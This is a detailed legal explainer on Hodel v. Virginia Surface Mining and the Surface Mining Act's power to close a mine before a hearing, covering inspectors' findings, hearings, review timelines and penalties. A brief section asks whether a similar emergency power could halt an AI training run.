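# Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining: closing a mine before a hearing, and what the ruling means for halting an AI training run

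## The mining law, the hearing rule and the lawsuit

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 (the Surface Mining Act), the federal law on the environmental and public-safety effects of coal mining. Section 521(a)(2) of the Act requires federal inspectors to order an immediate stop to all or part of a mining operation when they find imminent danger to the public or significant, imminent harm to the environment. This immediate cessation order takes effect before the mine's operator has had a hearing. Coal companies argued that the power denied them due process. A federal trial court in Virginia agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

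### The Buffalo Creek flood

Congress wrote the closure power with the Buffalo Creek flood in mind. Shortly before 8 a.m. on February 26, 1972, a dam of coal-mine waste gave way above Buffalo Creek, in Logan County, West Virginia, and released 132 million gallons of black water into a valley lined with mining communities. *The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (1973), the official state report by the Governor's Ad Hoc Commission of Inquiry, says the water tore out two more waste dams and then ran 17 miles in three hours as a wave 10 to 20 feet high. It wiped out the community of Saunders and destroyed all or part of sixteen others. The commission counted 507 houses lost, 1,000 people injured and 4,000 homeless. It put the dead at 118 or more, with seven people missing, while the Supreme Court's opinion gives 124 dead.

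The dam belonged to the Buffalo Mining Company, a subsidiary of the Pittston Company. It began as a refuse heap in the cheapest dumping spot in the valley. When the company had to stop discharging dirty water from its coal-cleaning plant into the creek, it turned the heap into a settling pond. Pittston officials called the flood "an act of God," while state and federal investigators blamed the company, as West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *February 26, 1972* recounts.

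The commission also found that the statutes on such dams were so loosely written that a court could hardly have ruled which agency had authority over the dams. Five years later, in its report on the bill, *Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977* (1977), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources blamed the flood partly on the same gap between state and federal agencies. It therefore wanted any federal inspector who found an imminent danger to close the mine, even on a visit meant only to monitor a state's enforcement.

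The remedy does not quite fit the disaster, because halting coal production does not lower the water behind a dam. The committee recognized this problem, so its bill also required the inspector to order steps to remove the danger wherever stopping work would not be enough.

### The Surface Mining Act

Buffalo Creek was one of many grievances. In 1968 Congress began hearings on surface mining, in which operators strip away soil and rock to reach the coal. Much of the evidence concerned ruined land and water, and one House committee estimated that acid drainage had spoiled 11,000 miles of streams. President Ford vetoed two versions of the bill before President Carter signed the Act on August 3, 1977. Until then no federal law had required coal operators to restore the land they mined, as Larson (2020) explains in *Reclamation of Coal Mining Operations*, a Congressional Research Service report.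 The coal states had laws of their own, but the Senate committee thought state agencies were short of money and inclined to protect local industry.

The Act created the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSM) inside the Interior Department and gave it rules to enforce. An operator needs a permit and must post a bond, which the regulator can draw on if the operator fails to restore the site. The operator must also meet performance standards, which require it to return the land to roughly its original contour, save the topsoil, replant, and limit disturbance to streams and groundwater. One standard governs waste piles that serve as dams. Despite the Act's name, the rules also cover the surface effects of underground mines.

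For an ordinary breach, an inspector issues a notice of violation. It gives the operator a fixed time, normally at most 90 days, to abate the violation, which means correcting it or removing the dangerous condition. An immediate cessation order allows no grace period.

Congress introduced the system in two phases. In the interim phase, OSM imposed some of the standards through regulations published in December 1977, and federal inspectors enforced them directly, regardless of what the states were doing. New mines had to comply from February 3, 1978, and most existing ones from May 3. The lawsuit arose in this phase, so it concerned closures by federal inspectors. In the permanent phase, a state can take over by submitting its own program and showing that its laws and staff meet the federal minimum. Once the Secretary of the Interior approves the program, the state issues permits and inspects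 the mines itself, an arrangement known as primacy. If a state declines or its program falls short, OSM regulates the mines there.

Most coal states chose primacy. *Regulating Active Coal Mines*, from OSM (now abbreviated OSMRE), lists 24 states that have it. OSM runs federal programs in twelve states, of which only Tennessee has active coal mines.

OSM still oversees the states with primacy. When it has reason to believe that a mine in one of them is breaking the law, it normally sends the state a ten-day notice, and the state must show within that time that it has acted or has good cause for not acting. How readily OSM should send these notices is politically disputed, and the agency rewrote its rules on them in 2020, 2024 and 2026, the last time in the states' favor. OSM skips the notice and inspects the mine itself if someone supplies adequate proof of imminent danger and the state has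 failed to take appropriate action, according to the agency's *Rescission of the "Ten-Day Notices and Corrective Action..."* in the Federal Register (2026).

### The right to a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law." Procedural due process is the part of this guarantee that requires fair procedure, usually notice and a hearing. The government can still take property, but people can contest the grounds, which is meant to prevent mistaken or unjustified deprivations, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*. The hearing ordinarily has to come before any significant loss of property. Otherwise, a mine operator who could have proved before a shutdown that a slope was stable might lose three weeks of production before getting the chance.

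Courts have long allowed exceptions, known as summary action, in which government action takes effect before the affected person has had a hearing. Some have nothing to do with danger. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* describes one of the Supreme Court's first rulings on the clause, which let the Treasury seize the property of a customs collector who allegedly owed it money and left the collector to sue for its return. Other exceptions rest on the risk that property will disappear. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), a case about cars that police had seized after drug arrests, the Supreme Court majority repeated that a state may take movable property immediately if the owner could otherwise remove, destroy or hide it. The government must ordinarily give notice and a hearing before it seizes land, but Annenberg Classroom's *Notice And Hearing Required Before Home Is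 Seized* notes that the 1993 ruling behind this rule allowed an exception for emergencies.

A coal mine cannot be moved or hidden, so the case for closing one without a hearing has to rest on danger. Under the emergency exception, the government may act first if delay would expose the public to serious harm, as long as it offers a prompt hearing afterwards. When property has been seized, courts decide whether the hearing came too late by looking at the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a hearing, and what harm the delay did. They can accept long delays. Halima Culley waited twenty months to get her car back after police found marijuana in it while her son was driving, though she caused much of the delay. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution did not entitle her to a preliminary hearing in the meantime.

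### The lawsuit

On October 23, 1978, less than nine months after the interim standards began to apply, the Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, 63 of its member companies, and four landowners sued the Secretary of the Interior in the federal district court for western Virginia. The state of Virginia and the town of Wise joined the plaintiffs, and a citizens' group and another Virginia town, St. Charles, joined the defense.

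After a 13-day trial, the court struck down several parts of the Act in January 1980, including the immediate cessation order, partly because three such orders against a single company had been overturned on administrative appeal. It barred the Secretary from enforcing those provisions, but the Supreme Court suspended the judgment until it could decide the appeal. Another trial court, in Tennessee, upheld the Act, while one in Iowa rejected most of the constitutional arguments but blocked some enforcement provisions, and one in Indiana struck down parts of the Act. The Supreme Court heard argument in the Virginia case on February 23, 1981, and decided it on June 15, together with the appeal from Indiana. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for eight justices, Justice William Rehnquist agreed only with the result, and nobody dissented.

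The coal companies had brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid as written. An as-applied challenge is a claim that officials used a law unlawfully in a particular case. An operator makes a facial challenge by arguing that no inspector may ever close a mine without a prior hearing, and an as-applied challenge by arguing that one closure, on its own facts, denied the operator due process.

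Facial challenges are hard to win, at least in theory. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), six years after *Hodel*, the Court required the challenger to show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the law would be valid. *Facial v. As Applied Challenges* calls this test extremely rigorous but adds that courts vary in the standard they use. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that federal courts should not hear facial challenges at all, a position that *Facial Challenges, Remedies, and the Judicial Power* (2025) disputes. Still, *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability* describes facial challenges as the norm among the Court's constitutional cases.

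In *Hodel*, Marshall upheld the Act only "in the context of a facial challenge." The ruling establishes that the government can use the closure power lawfully, but a particular closure could still be unlawful.

Most of the opinion concerns federal power over land use, which the plaintiffs regarded as the states' business. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for finding that surface mining affects that commerce. It found ample support in the congressional hearings, and added that national standards keep states from undercutting one another to attract coal production. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. The trial court thought the Act intruded on those powers, above all by making operators restore steep slopes, where 95 percent of Virginia's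 strippable coal lies. Marshall replied that the Act regulates private mine operators and compels no state to do anything, since the federal government will do the regulating wherever a state declines. The closure of mines without a prior hearing occupies only pages 298 to 303 of an opinion that runs from page 268 to page 305. The Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Pens Sweeping Endorsement of Surface Mining Law* (1981) also treated the due process rulings briefly, summarizing them in a single paragraph.

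### What a training run is

An AI training run is a continuous computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which a developer's computers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which an interrupted run can resume. Some people who study AI risk worry that a model could become dangerous during training, before its release, and that an ordinary hearing could outlast the run. This raises the question of whether a government official could order a run to stop at once and hear the developer afterwards. Federal mine inspectors have had a similar power since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Hodel*.

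## What an inspector must find before closing a mine

Under section 521(a)(2), now section 1271 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, an immediate cessation order starts with a federal inspection. An inspector who determines that something at the mine puts public health or safety in imminent danger "shall immediately order a cessation" of the operation or the relevant part of it. The same duty applies if something there is doing "significant, imminent environmental harm" or could reasonably be expected to do it. The word "imminent" has a technical meaning here and causes most of the difficulty.

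### The inspection, the finding and the order

Any federal inspection can lead to a closure, whether the inspector came on a routine visit, to check on a state's enforcement, or because a neighbor reported a problem. A neighbor who reported the problem has a right to come along. Fewer kinds of inspection can lead to a notice of violation. Section 521(a)(3) lists them, and in all of them OSM itself is enforcing the law.

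Lawyers argued for years over whether the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSM) could also issue notices of violation, a milder sanction than closure, in a state with primacy. OSM's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1986), which answered a question from a Virginia assistant attorney general, traces the agency's changes of position. OSM's draft rules of 1978 prohibited such notices, and its final rules of 1979 allowed them. In 1981 it proposed to drop them again, but in 1983 it decided to keep them. Even the 1981 proposal left OSM free to close a dangerous mine in those states.

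"The Secretary or his authorized representative" makes the finding, and in practice that is the inspector at the site. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources thought inspectors were best placed to recognize and control problems, and pointed out that federal mine safety law relied on them in the same way.

Because the inspector "shall" give the order, an inspector who finds imminent danger must stop the work and may not weigh lost coal or lost wages against the danger. An inspector who thinks a closure would be excessive can reconsider the finding, either by concluding that the danger is not imminent or by closing a smaller part of the mine, if only that part is relevant to the danger.

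An inspector need not find a breach of the law, because section 521(a)(2) covers "any condition or practices" as well as violations. The Senate committee explained that neither Congress nor a regulator could foresee every hazard of an activity as complex as surface mining. An operator who fully complies with a valid permit may therefore still face closure if, for example, a week of heavy rain has made an approved waste pile unstable.

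Justice Marshall's summary of the provision in the Supreme Court's opinion could easily mislead a reader. He described a power to close an operation that is "in violation of the Act or a permit condition," omitting the conditions and practices that the Act also covers. They do appear in the statutory definition he quoted three pages later. He also misquoted the Act's "imminent danger" as "immediate danger." As the Act defines it, an imminent danger may be weeks away rather than about to strike. These errors do not narrow the power, because the Court was ruling on the provision that Congress enacted.

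### Imminent danger to the public

Section 701(8) of the Act defines an imminent danger as a condition, practice or violation that "could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm" to people outside the permit area before anyone can abate it. The permit area is the land shown on the operator's approved map and covered by the operator's bond, and markers on the ground must make it easy to identify.

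This limit excludes dangers that threaten only miners. If a rock face threatens only the crew working beneath it, the inspector cannot treat it as an imminent danger under the Surface Mining Act, however likely it is to fall. The crew has to rely on federal mine safety law, which the Act leaves in force. The Senate committee stated a broader aim in its commentary, that neither miners nor people living near mines should face greater dangers than the average American worker or citizen.

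Under the test Congress wrote, a reasonable expectation of death or serious injury exists if a rational person, subjected to the same peril, "would not expose himself or herself to the danger" for as long as abatement takes. Congress did not say how probable the harm must be. OSM's regulation, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, uses nearly the same test, with the wording "would avoid exposure."

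In effect, the inspector has to imagine living below the dam until the repairs are done. Few people would stay in a house with a one-in-ten chance of being swept away that week, so a danger can be imminent even though the inspector expects the dam to hold. The test is still somewhat imprecise, because sensible people differ about which risks they would accept. The trial court and the Supreme Court later disagreed about whether criteria of this kind were objective enough to justify closing a business without a hearing.

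Under the rest of the definition, the inspector compares the time until the harm could occur with the time abatement would take. Suppose an inspector finds water seeping through a waste dam above a row of houses. Engineers think the dam could fail within 3 days, and draining and strengthening it would take 10. The flood could arrive a week before the crew finishes, so the danger is imminent and the inspector must give the order.

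If the engineers are instead confident that the dam will hold for 10 days, and the repair takes 3, the crew can finish with a week to spare. The danger is then not imminent in the Act's sense, even though the dam is just as full and the houses are just as close. If the seepage violates a rule, the inspector can issue a notice of violation with a three-day deadline. If it violates no rule, the inspector can't issue any order under section 521.

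No fixed number of days therefore makes a danger imminent. A dam that could fail in two months qualifies if the repair takes three. Read literally, the definition excludes a dam that will fail tomorrow if an hour's pumping would make it safe, even if the operator is unwilling to start, because the definition depends on how long abatement takes. The rational-person test softens that result, because a sensible person might refuse to stand below such a dam even for an hour.

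The inspector has to estimate both periods, possibly quickly and on site. A mistake about the repair matters as much as a mistake about the dam. An inspector who thinks a 2-day repair will take 10 days could close a mine that has ample time to fix the problem.

### Significant, imminent environmental harm

Beck (1996) points out in *The Federal Role under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act* that Congress did not define the significant, imminent environmental harm an inspector must find, so OSM defined it by regulation. An environmental harm is any adverse impact on land, air or water resources, including plants and animals. It is significant if it is "appreciable and not immediately reparable." It is imminent if it is already happening, or if it may reasonably be expected before the end of the "reasonable abatement time" that an inspector would set in a notice of violation.

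For environmental harm, the inspector again compares two periods: how soon the harm would occur, and how long a reasonable notice would allow for abatement. The notice could allow anything up to the normal limit of 90 days. For danger to people, the second period is instead how soon the hazard can be abated.

Suppose nobody lives below the dam, but it will start spilling silt into a trout stream on day 20. A crew working around the clock could repair it in 10 days, while a reasonable notice would give the operator 30. OSM's regulation uses the 30 days, so the harm counts as imminent, though it would not if measured against the 10. Beck traces the regulation's wording to the Senate committee's report, which he reads as calling for less imminence than the test for danger to people requires.

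Taken alone, the two definitions could let an inspector act earlier to protect a stream than to protect a household. The difference probably matters little for a failing dam or a sliding hillside, which would damage land and water as well as hurt people, because the inspector needs only one of the two grounds. It could matter more for hazards such as rock thrown by blasting, which can kill someone without doing much harm to the environment.

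The bar for significance is fairly low. In 1975 the House of Representatives tried to limit closures to "irreparable" harm, but the conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills left the word out. Two years later the Senate committee wrote that an inspector could close a mine over physically repairable damage. It wanted the inspector to consider the difficulty of repair, the area affected, and the intensity and duration of the damage. OSM's two-part definition is simpler and easier to satisfy. A mile of muddied stream that would take a month to clear meets it, because the harm is both appreciable and not immediately reparable.

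Beck finds a similar example in the Senate's 1973 debate on an earlier bill. Senator Howard Baker asked what would happen if waste rock from a mountaintop mine got loose and people woke up to a heavily silted river. Senator Henry Jackson replied that "the operation could be shut down" and that the operator would have to correct the problem. Beck suggests judging significance by the value of the resource at risk, since the Act recognizes that coal regions differ, but the regulation makes no such adjustment.

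### What the order stops and what it requires

The inspector must put the order in writing and sign it. OSM's closure rule, section 843.11 in the eCFR's *Federal Enforcement* (1982), requires the inspector to describe with reasonable specificity the condition, practice or violation, the remedy, the time for abatement where one is appropriate, and the part of the mine affected. With these details, the operator knows what to fix and, if it disagrees, what to contest.

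The inspector can hand the order to whoever appears to be in charge or, if that person is not there, to any employee at the site. The order counts as delivered even if the employee refuses to take it.

The inspector closes only the portion of the mine "relevant to the condition, practice, or violation." If blasting in one pit is throwing rock onto a public road, the order can stop the blasting and let the company keep loading coal on the far side of the property. How much the operator loses therefore depends partly on how the inspector draws the boundary. If the whole site drains into one failing pond, the inspector may have to close all of it.

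If stopping work will not remove the danger, the inspector must also order the operator to take "whatever steps the Secretary deems necessary," which the Act calls affirmative obligations. OSM's rule sets the required pace as the "most expeditious manner physically possible," with no allowance for cost. The interim-phase version, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, adds that inspectors may require operators to use existing or additional workers and equipment.

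Through these duties, an order can govern how a company mines as well as when it must stop. Beck describes an underground operation run by M & J Coal, where the ground above the workings sank. Cracks opened in the surface, buildings began to collapse, gas and water lines broke, and electric lines were pulled taut. The state declined to act, and in 1986 OSM issued a cessation order requiring the company to protect the public from the cracks, restore the land's capacity to support buildings, and follow a revised plan for controlling the sinking. The company said the revised plan forced it to leave another 99,700 tons of coal in the ground and lose $580,000 in profits.

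Although the Act refers to halting "surface coal mining and reclamation operations," OSM's rule keeps reclamation and other protective work going during a closure unless the order provides otherwise. A mine can become more dangerous if everyone leaves. Water still collects in the pit, for instance, so someone has to run the pumps and maintain the settling ponds.

The closure lasts until an inspector determines that the operator has abated the danger, or until OSM changes or withdraws the order. It also lapses after 30 days if OSM has not held a hearing at or near the mine, unless the operator has waived the hearing or agreed to a later date. Once the operator has abated everything the order lists, the inspector must end the order by written notice. OSM can still impose penalties for the original violation.

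### Mining without a permit

In one common situation, mining without a valid permit, the inspector does not have to make the time comparison. Under 30 CFR 843.11(a)(2), surface coal mining without a valid permit automatically counts as a practice that causes, or can reasonably be expected to cause, significant and imminent environmental harm. The inspector must therefore order the mining to stop, even if the stream below the mine is clear.

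The rule has two exceptions. One applies to an operator who is continuing a previously permitted operation without interruption and has filed a complete application for a new permit on time. The other applies to mines that operated lawfully without a permit during the interim phase because their state did not require one.

Beck thinks OSM adopted the rule to make up for an omission by Congress, which had not specifically authorized closure for mining without a permit. A practical argument for the rule is that regulators use the permit process to check an operator's plans for drainage, waste and restoration before digging begins, and the permit comes with a bond. Without a permit, there may be no plan to inspect and no money to repair the damage.

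Even so, the rule stretches the statute, because Congress required a finding of significant, imminent harm and OSM treats a missing permit as conclusive proof of it. An inspector must immediately close a small, tidy mine that has no permit, but may have to give a large mine that is breaking its permit's conditions time to comply, even though the large mine might do more damage.

### Notices, missed deadlines and lost permits

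The Senate committee expected inspectors to handle "the great majority of compliance problems" through notices of violation. A notice lists the violation, the remedy, the deadline and the part of the mine affected, and mining can normally continue while the operator corrects the violation. The inspector may extend the deadline within the 90-day limit if the operator has been diligent.

OSM's rules allow an operator more than 90 days to correct a violation only if a permit or approval is late through no fault of the operator, if a court order, a strike or the weather prevents the work, or if faster work would break mine safety standards. The operator must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, and the inspector needs approval for the extension from OSM's director or the director's delegate. An inspector can issue an immediate cessation order without such approval.

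If the operator misses the final deadline for fixing a violation, the inspector must order a closure under section 521(a)(3). This order also stops work at once, but the inspector need only find that the violation continues, not that it is dangerous. By then the operator has had a written warning and time to act. If the operator has missed only an interim step, the inspector may, but need not, close the relevant part of the mine.

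An operator can lose its permit for repeated violations. Under OSM's rules, the agency's director, not the inspector, starts the process by ordering the operator to show cause why it should keep the permit. The director must find both a pattern of violations and fault, meaning that the operator broke the rules willfully or through indifference, lack of diligence or lack of reasonable care. Violations found during two federal inspections within twelve months can be enough to establish a pattern. If inspectors find the same or related violations during three or more inspections in that period, the director must review the operator's record. A contractor's violations count against the permit holder unless the holder proves deliberate sabotage.

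An operator that answers the order can have a public hearing before it loses the permit. OSM's rules provide for thirty days' notice of the hearing and a decision within sixty days after it. The Senate committee expected the operator to keep mining in the meantime if it was otherwise obeying the law. An immediate cessation order, by contrast, stops the mine before a hearing, and the operator's lack of fault is no defense.

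The difference follows from urgency, not from the size of the loss. A decision to take away a permit can usually wait a few months, even though it can end mining at a site for good. A closure may last only a day, but it must come before the dam fails to be of any use. The Senate committee defended requiring fault to take away a permit partly by pointing to how strict the closure power was. An inspector could still close the mine if the operator's conduct created an emergency during the permit proceedings.

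Under section 521(d), the federal government can approve a state for primacy only if the state's sanctions are "no less stringent" than the federal ones and its procedures are the same or similar. State inspectors in most coal states therefore have a closure power modeled on the federal one, and OSM's inspectors retain their own.

### From "may" to "shall"

Congress took several years to arrive at this design. A 1972 Senate bill, S. 630, did not distinguish emergencies from ordinary violations. The Secretary would notify the violator and the state, wait thirty days, and then order the operator to comply. According to the COALEX report, the bill's wording closely resembled that of other environmental laws, such as the Clean Air Act.

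S. 425, which the Senate passed in October 1973, included a power to close mines immediately. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Surface Mining Reclamation Act* (1973) gives the bill's text as it stood that September. The Secretary or an inspector "may immediately order a cessation" on finding a violation that creates a danger to life, health or property, or that would cause significant harm to the environment. This power was narrower than the one Congress finally enacted because the order was optional and required a violation, but broader because the danger did not have to be imminent and a threat to property was enough. The operator was entitled to a hearing within three days of the order.

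The House rewrote the provision in 1974, in H.R. 11500. According to Beck, the House added dangerous conditions and practices to violations as grounds for closure, required the danger or harm to be imminent, and replaced "may" with "shall." The conference committee adopted the House's version, and the closure power kept essentially that form through President Ford's two vetoes. In 1977 Congress added the sentence on affirmative obligations.

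The Senate committee's distrust of state agencies suggests why Congress wanted to make closing a mine a duty, because an inspector who has no choice is harder to pressure. The 1973 bill would have let an inspector leave a mine open while the dam above a town was failing, or close one over a violation that the operator had ample time to correct, but the House's text ruled out both.

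## How a closed mine is heard and what defiance costs

Suppose the inspector at the seeping waste dam above the houses hands the mine's operator an immediate cessation order on a Monday, day 0. The operator's engineer thinks the dam is sound. The operator can ask OSM for an informal hearing near the mine and apply for formal review by an administrative law judge, who holds trial-like hearings inside a government department. It can also ask for temporary relief, which would suspend the order while its validity is under review.

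Filing these papers does not reopen the mine. Under section 525 of the Surface Mining Act, in the U.S. Code, an application for review does not suspend an order. The Interior Department's hearing rules, in eCFR's *Specific Rules Applicable to Hearings and Appeals Concerning Surface Coal Mining*, also keep the order in force during the review unless the operator wins temporary relief.

The table follows an operator who files everything on day 2. It assumes that no public holidays intervene and that each official takes the full time allowed.

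| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The inspector serves the order and mining stops. |
| 2 (Wednesday) | The operator requests temporary relief and an informal hearing, and applies for expedited formal review. |
| 9 | Deadline for the judge's answer on temporary relief. After a refusal, the operator can go to federal court. |
| 17 or 23 | Deadline for the judge's decision on the order itself, depending on whether weekends count. |
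| 30 | The order expires unless OSM has held the informal hearing. OSM's proposed penalty is also due. |
| 35 | Deadline for OSM's written decision, if the informal hearing ended on day 30. |
| 44 | Deadline for the appeal board's decision. |
| 60 | Deadline for paying a penalty that OSM proposed on day 30, or for putting the money in escrow to contest it. |
| 74 | Deadline for asking a federal court to review a board decision dated day 44. |

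### Temporary relief

An operator's quickest way to reopen without giving in is to request temporary relief. The Act gives the Secretary of the Interior, in practice an administrative law judge, five days to answer. Under Interior's rules these are working days, so the wait can last a full calendar week. The five days start only when both the hearings office and the department's regional lawyer have the application. An operator who leaves out required information or asks for a delay loses the right to an answer within that time. The trial judge in the Virginia case wanted to cut the period to 24 hours, but the Supreme Court left it at five days.

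The judge can grant relief only after a hearing in the locality of the mine. The operator must show a substantial likelihood of winning the review, and reopening must not adversely affect public health or safety or cause significant, imminent environmental harm. The trial judge pointed out in *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* (Williams, 1980) that the Act does not require a hearing to deny relief.

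The operator's losses are not on this list. When the government asked Williams to put his ruling on hold while it appealed, he applied a more general test, which included whether the applicant would suffer irreparable injury and whether a delay would substantially harm others. A mine operator doesn't have to prove irreparable injury to get temporary relief from the department. But if reopening the mine would endanger the public, the department's judge must refuse, even if the company is going bankrupt.

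In the dam example, the operator's engineer has to convince the judge that the dam is probably safe, which would nearly win the whole case. A technical objection isn't enough to reopen the mine before the case is decided if reopening would put the houses at risk, even if the inspector's order was so vague that a judge would probably overturn it.

After a refusal, the operator can appeal to the department's Interior Board of Land Appeals or go to the federal district court. The court must notify all the parties and give them a chance to speak. It may then suspend the order if the operator shows a substantial likelihood of winning in the end and if reopening would meet the same safety and environmental conditions. The Act sets no deadline for the court to rule.

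However, an operator can't start in court. In 1981 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a company challenging cessation orders against its coal-loading operations had to apply to the Secretary first, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Shawnee Coal Co. v. Andrus* (1981).

It is less clear what an operator can do if the department misses the five-day deadline. OSM ordered Mullins Coal to stop mining after the company failed to correct an unstable landslide, and the Secretary did not answer the company's request for temporary relief in time. The government argued that the company had given up its right to a five-day answer by filing an incomplete application, according to the trial court's opinion in *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark*. In January 1985 the court held that the missed deadline had made it futile to keep seeking relief inside the department, according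 to ELR's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985). Less than three months later, ELR reports, the Fourth Circuit ruled that the Act requires an operator whose mine has been closed to exhaust its administrative remedies before going to court. An operator that has heard nothing by day 9 is therefore in a weak position, because it has no refusal to challenge.

### The informal hearing

OSM must hold the informal hearing within 30 days to keep the order from lapsing. Under section 521(a)(5), in the U.S. Code, the hearing must be public and take place at the mine or close enough to view it during the proceedings. An OSM representative conducts the hearing and can accept arguments and information from anyone who attends, including the neighbor who reported the dam. Under OSM's rules in the eCFR, the hearing doesn't have to follow the procedures for formal adjudication, and OSM's nearest office counts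 as close enough to the mine unless the operator asks for somewhere closer and OSM agrees.

OSM has five days after the hearing ends to affirm, change or cancel the order in writing. Under the rules Williams reviewed in 1980, it had 15 days.

Because of the expiry date, OSM can't keep a mine closed indefinitely by ignoring the operator, but OSM's rules weaken that protection. Within five days of serving the order, OSM can notify the operator that it will lose its right to a hearing unless it requests one within 30 days. If the operator doesn't request one, the order no longer expires on day 30.

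If OSM receives the request after day 21, it gets one extra day to hold the hearing for each day the request is late. An operator who asks on day 26 may have to wait until day 35, while the operator in the table, who asked on day 2, keeps the original deadline.

The hearing lets a mine operator get an obvious error corrected without preparing for a trial. Its weakness is that the agency that closed the mine also decides whether the closure was right. An operator who loses at the hearing, or never asks for one, can still seek formal review.

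### Formal review

Formal review takes place outside OSM but inside the Interior Department. An operator normally has 30 days after receiving the order to apply. If it wants expedited review, it must also notify the department's regional lawyer within 15 days. The application must identify every witness, summarize their testimony in detail and include copies of the documents the operator will use. Few companies could prepare all this in two days, so the table shows something close to the fastest possible case.

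Once the application is complete, the other parties have five working days to respond. The judge must give at least five working days' notice of the hearing and decide the case within 15 days of the complete application. A party who receives an unfavorable written decision has two working days to appeal. The board must then decide within 30 days of the complete application, not of the appeal.

These 30 days exclude weekends, federal holidays and other nonbusiness days, so they last about six calendar weeks. This rule mentions only the 30-day period, but if the judge's 15 days work the same way, the judge has about three weeks. An operator who waits until day 30 to apply might not get the board's decision until day 72.

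Operators can lose the right to this schedule. A judge can treat an incomplete application as a waiver, or start counting the days only when the operator has completed it. Requesting a delay also waives the right, and calling an undisclosed witness can pause the count while the other side prepares. An operator who wins temporary relief also gives up the expedited decision, which makes sense because its mine is open again. An operator who chooses the ordinary procedure should get a final administrative decision within 120 days.

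An operator that loses before the board has 30 days to seek review in federal district court. The court considers only the record made inside the department and must accept findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. A company that finds a better dam expert after the hearing therefore can't simply present the new testimony in court.

### Who has to prove what

Under Interior's rules, OSM must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify the order if nobody contradicts it. The operator then carries the burden of persuasion, so it must convince the judge that the order was wrong.

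Suppose the inspector testifies that the dam could fail within 3 days and would take 10 days to repair. That would probably establish a prima facie case. The operator's engineer replies that the dam would hold for 20 days. If the judge finds both witnesses equally convincing, the order stands, even though the government has not shown that the danger was more likely real than not.

An operator whose mine was wrongly closed therefore has to prove that the danger was absent or less urgent than the inspector thought. The order can also require immediate work on the dam, which may change the evidence before the hearing. An operator who drains the water to comply may find it harder to show how stable the dam had been.

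One can reasonably argue that the operator should bear the burden. The company usually knows more about its own dam, and reopening a dangerous mine could kill people, while keeping a safe one closed mainly costs money. But the risk to life can't explain every case, because the same burden applies when OSM closes a mine only to protect a stream, and even when an operator challenges an ordinary notice of violation.

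If the company wins the review, the order is lifted, but sections 525 and 526 provide no payment for the coal it failed to produce in the meantime. The Secretary or a court may award the company reasonable costs, including lawyers' fees, but may also order it to pay someone else's.

For some operators, the cheapest response will be to do the work even if they think the order is wrong. If two days of pumping would satisfy the inspector, pumping would reopen the mine sooner than a judge could. The operator can still dispute the alleged violation when OSM proposes a penalty.

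### Civil penalties

Section 518 of the Surface Mining Act allows the Office of Surface Mining (OSM) to impose a civil penalty for a violation, and requires it to do so if the violation leads to a cessation order. The original maximum was $5,000 per violation, and OSM may count each day of a continuing violation separately.

Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to $20,988 (OSMRE, *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments*, 2025). It did not change in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the necessary price data, according to a memorandum from the White House budget director (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). The federal increases do not affect penalties in states with primacy, which set their own.

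OSM calculates a penalty using a point system set out in the Code of Federal Regulations. It adds points for the mine's previous violations, the seriousness of the new one and the operator's negligence, and subtracts up to 10 for unusually rapid compliance. Suppose OSM gives the dam's operator 1 point for an earlier violation, 12 because a failure was likely, 15 because a flood would do severe damage outside the permit area, and 8 for negligence. The total is 36 points, which means a penalty of $6,717. If the operator repairs the dam quickly enough to earn the full reduction, the penalty falls to $2,519.

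The rules require a penalty "for each cessation order," while section 518 of the Act refers more narrowly to operators who commit violations. An operator whose mine was closed without any violation would therefore have a good argument that it owes nothing.

Williams thought the penalties made closure without a prior hearing much harsher. He reasoned that an operator might wait 30 days for a hearing while OSM counted a new violation each day. At the original maximum of $5,000 per violation, the operator could owe $150,000 "without having had a hearing of any kind." At the current maximum, the total would be $629,640.

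This is a worst case for a single violation. OSM does not have to charge the maximum or count every day, and the operator may get a hearing on temporary relief much sooner. The operator also won't have paid by day 30, because the Act requires an opportunity for a public hearing before the penalty becomes final. Still, an operator who leaves the dam alone because it believes the dam is sound risks a larger penalty each day it waits.

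To contest the proposed penalty before a judge, the operator must pay the full amount within 30 days. OSM holds the money in escrow until the dispute is over. If the operator wins, it gets the money back with interest of at least 6 percent a year. An operator that misses the deadline loses the right to contest the penalty. But under Interior's rules, missing it does not count as admitting the violation if a review of the closure is already pending.

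Before it pays, the operator can send OSM written information within 15 days of receiving the order and later request an informal conference, where an OSM officer may raise, lower or cancel the proposed penalty. If the case reaches a judge, the operator has the burden of persuasion on whether the violation occurred, and OSM has it on the amount of the penalty.

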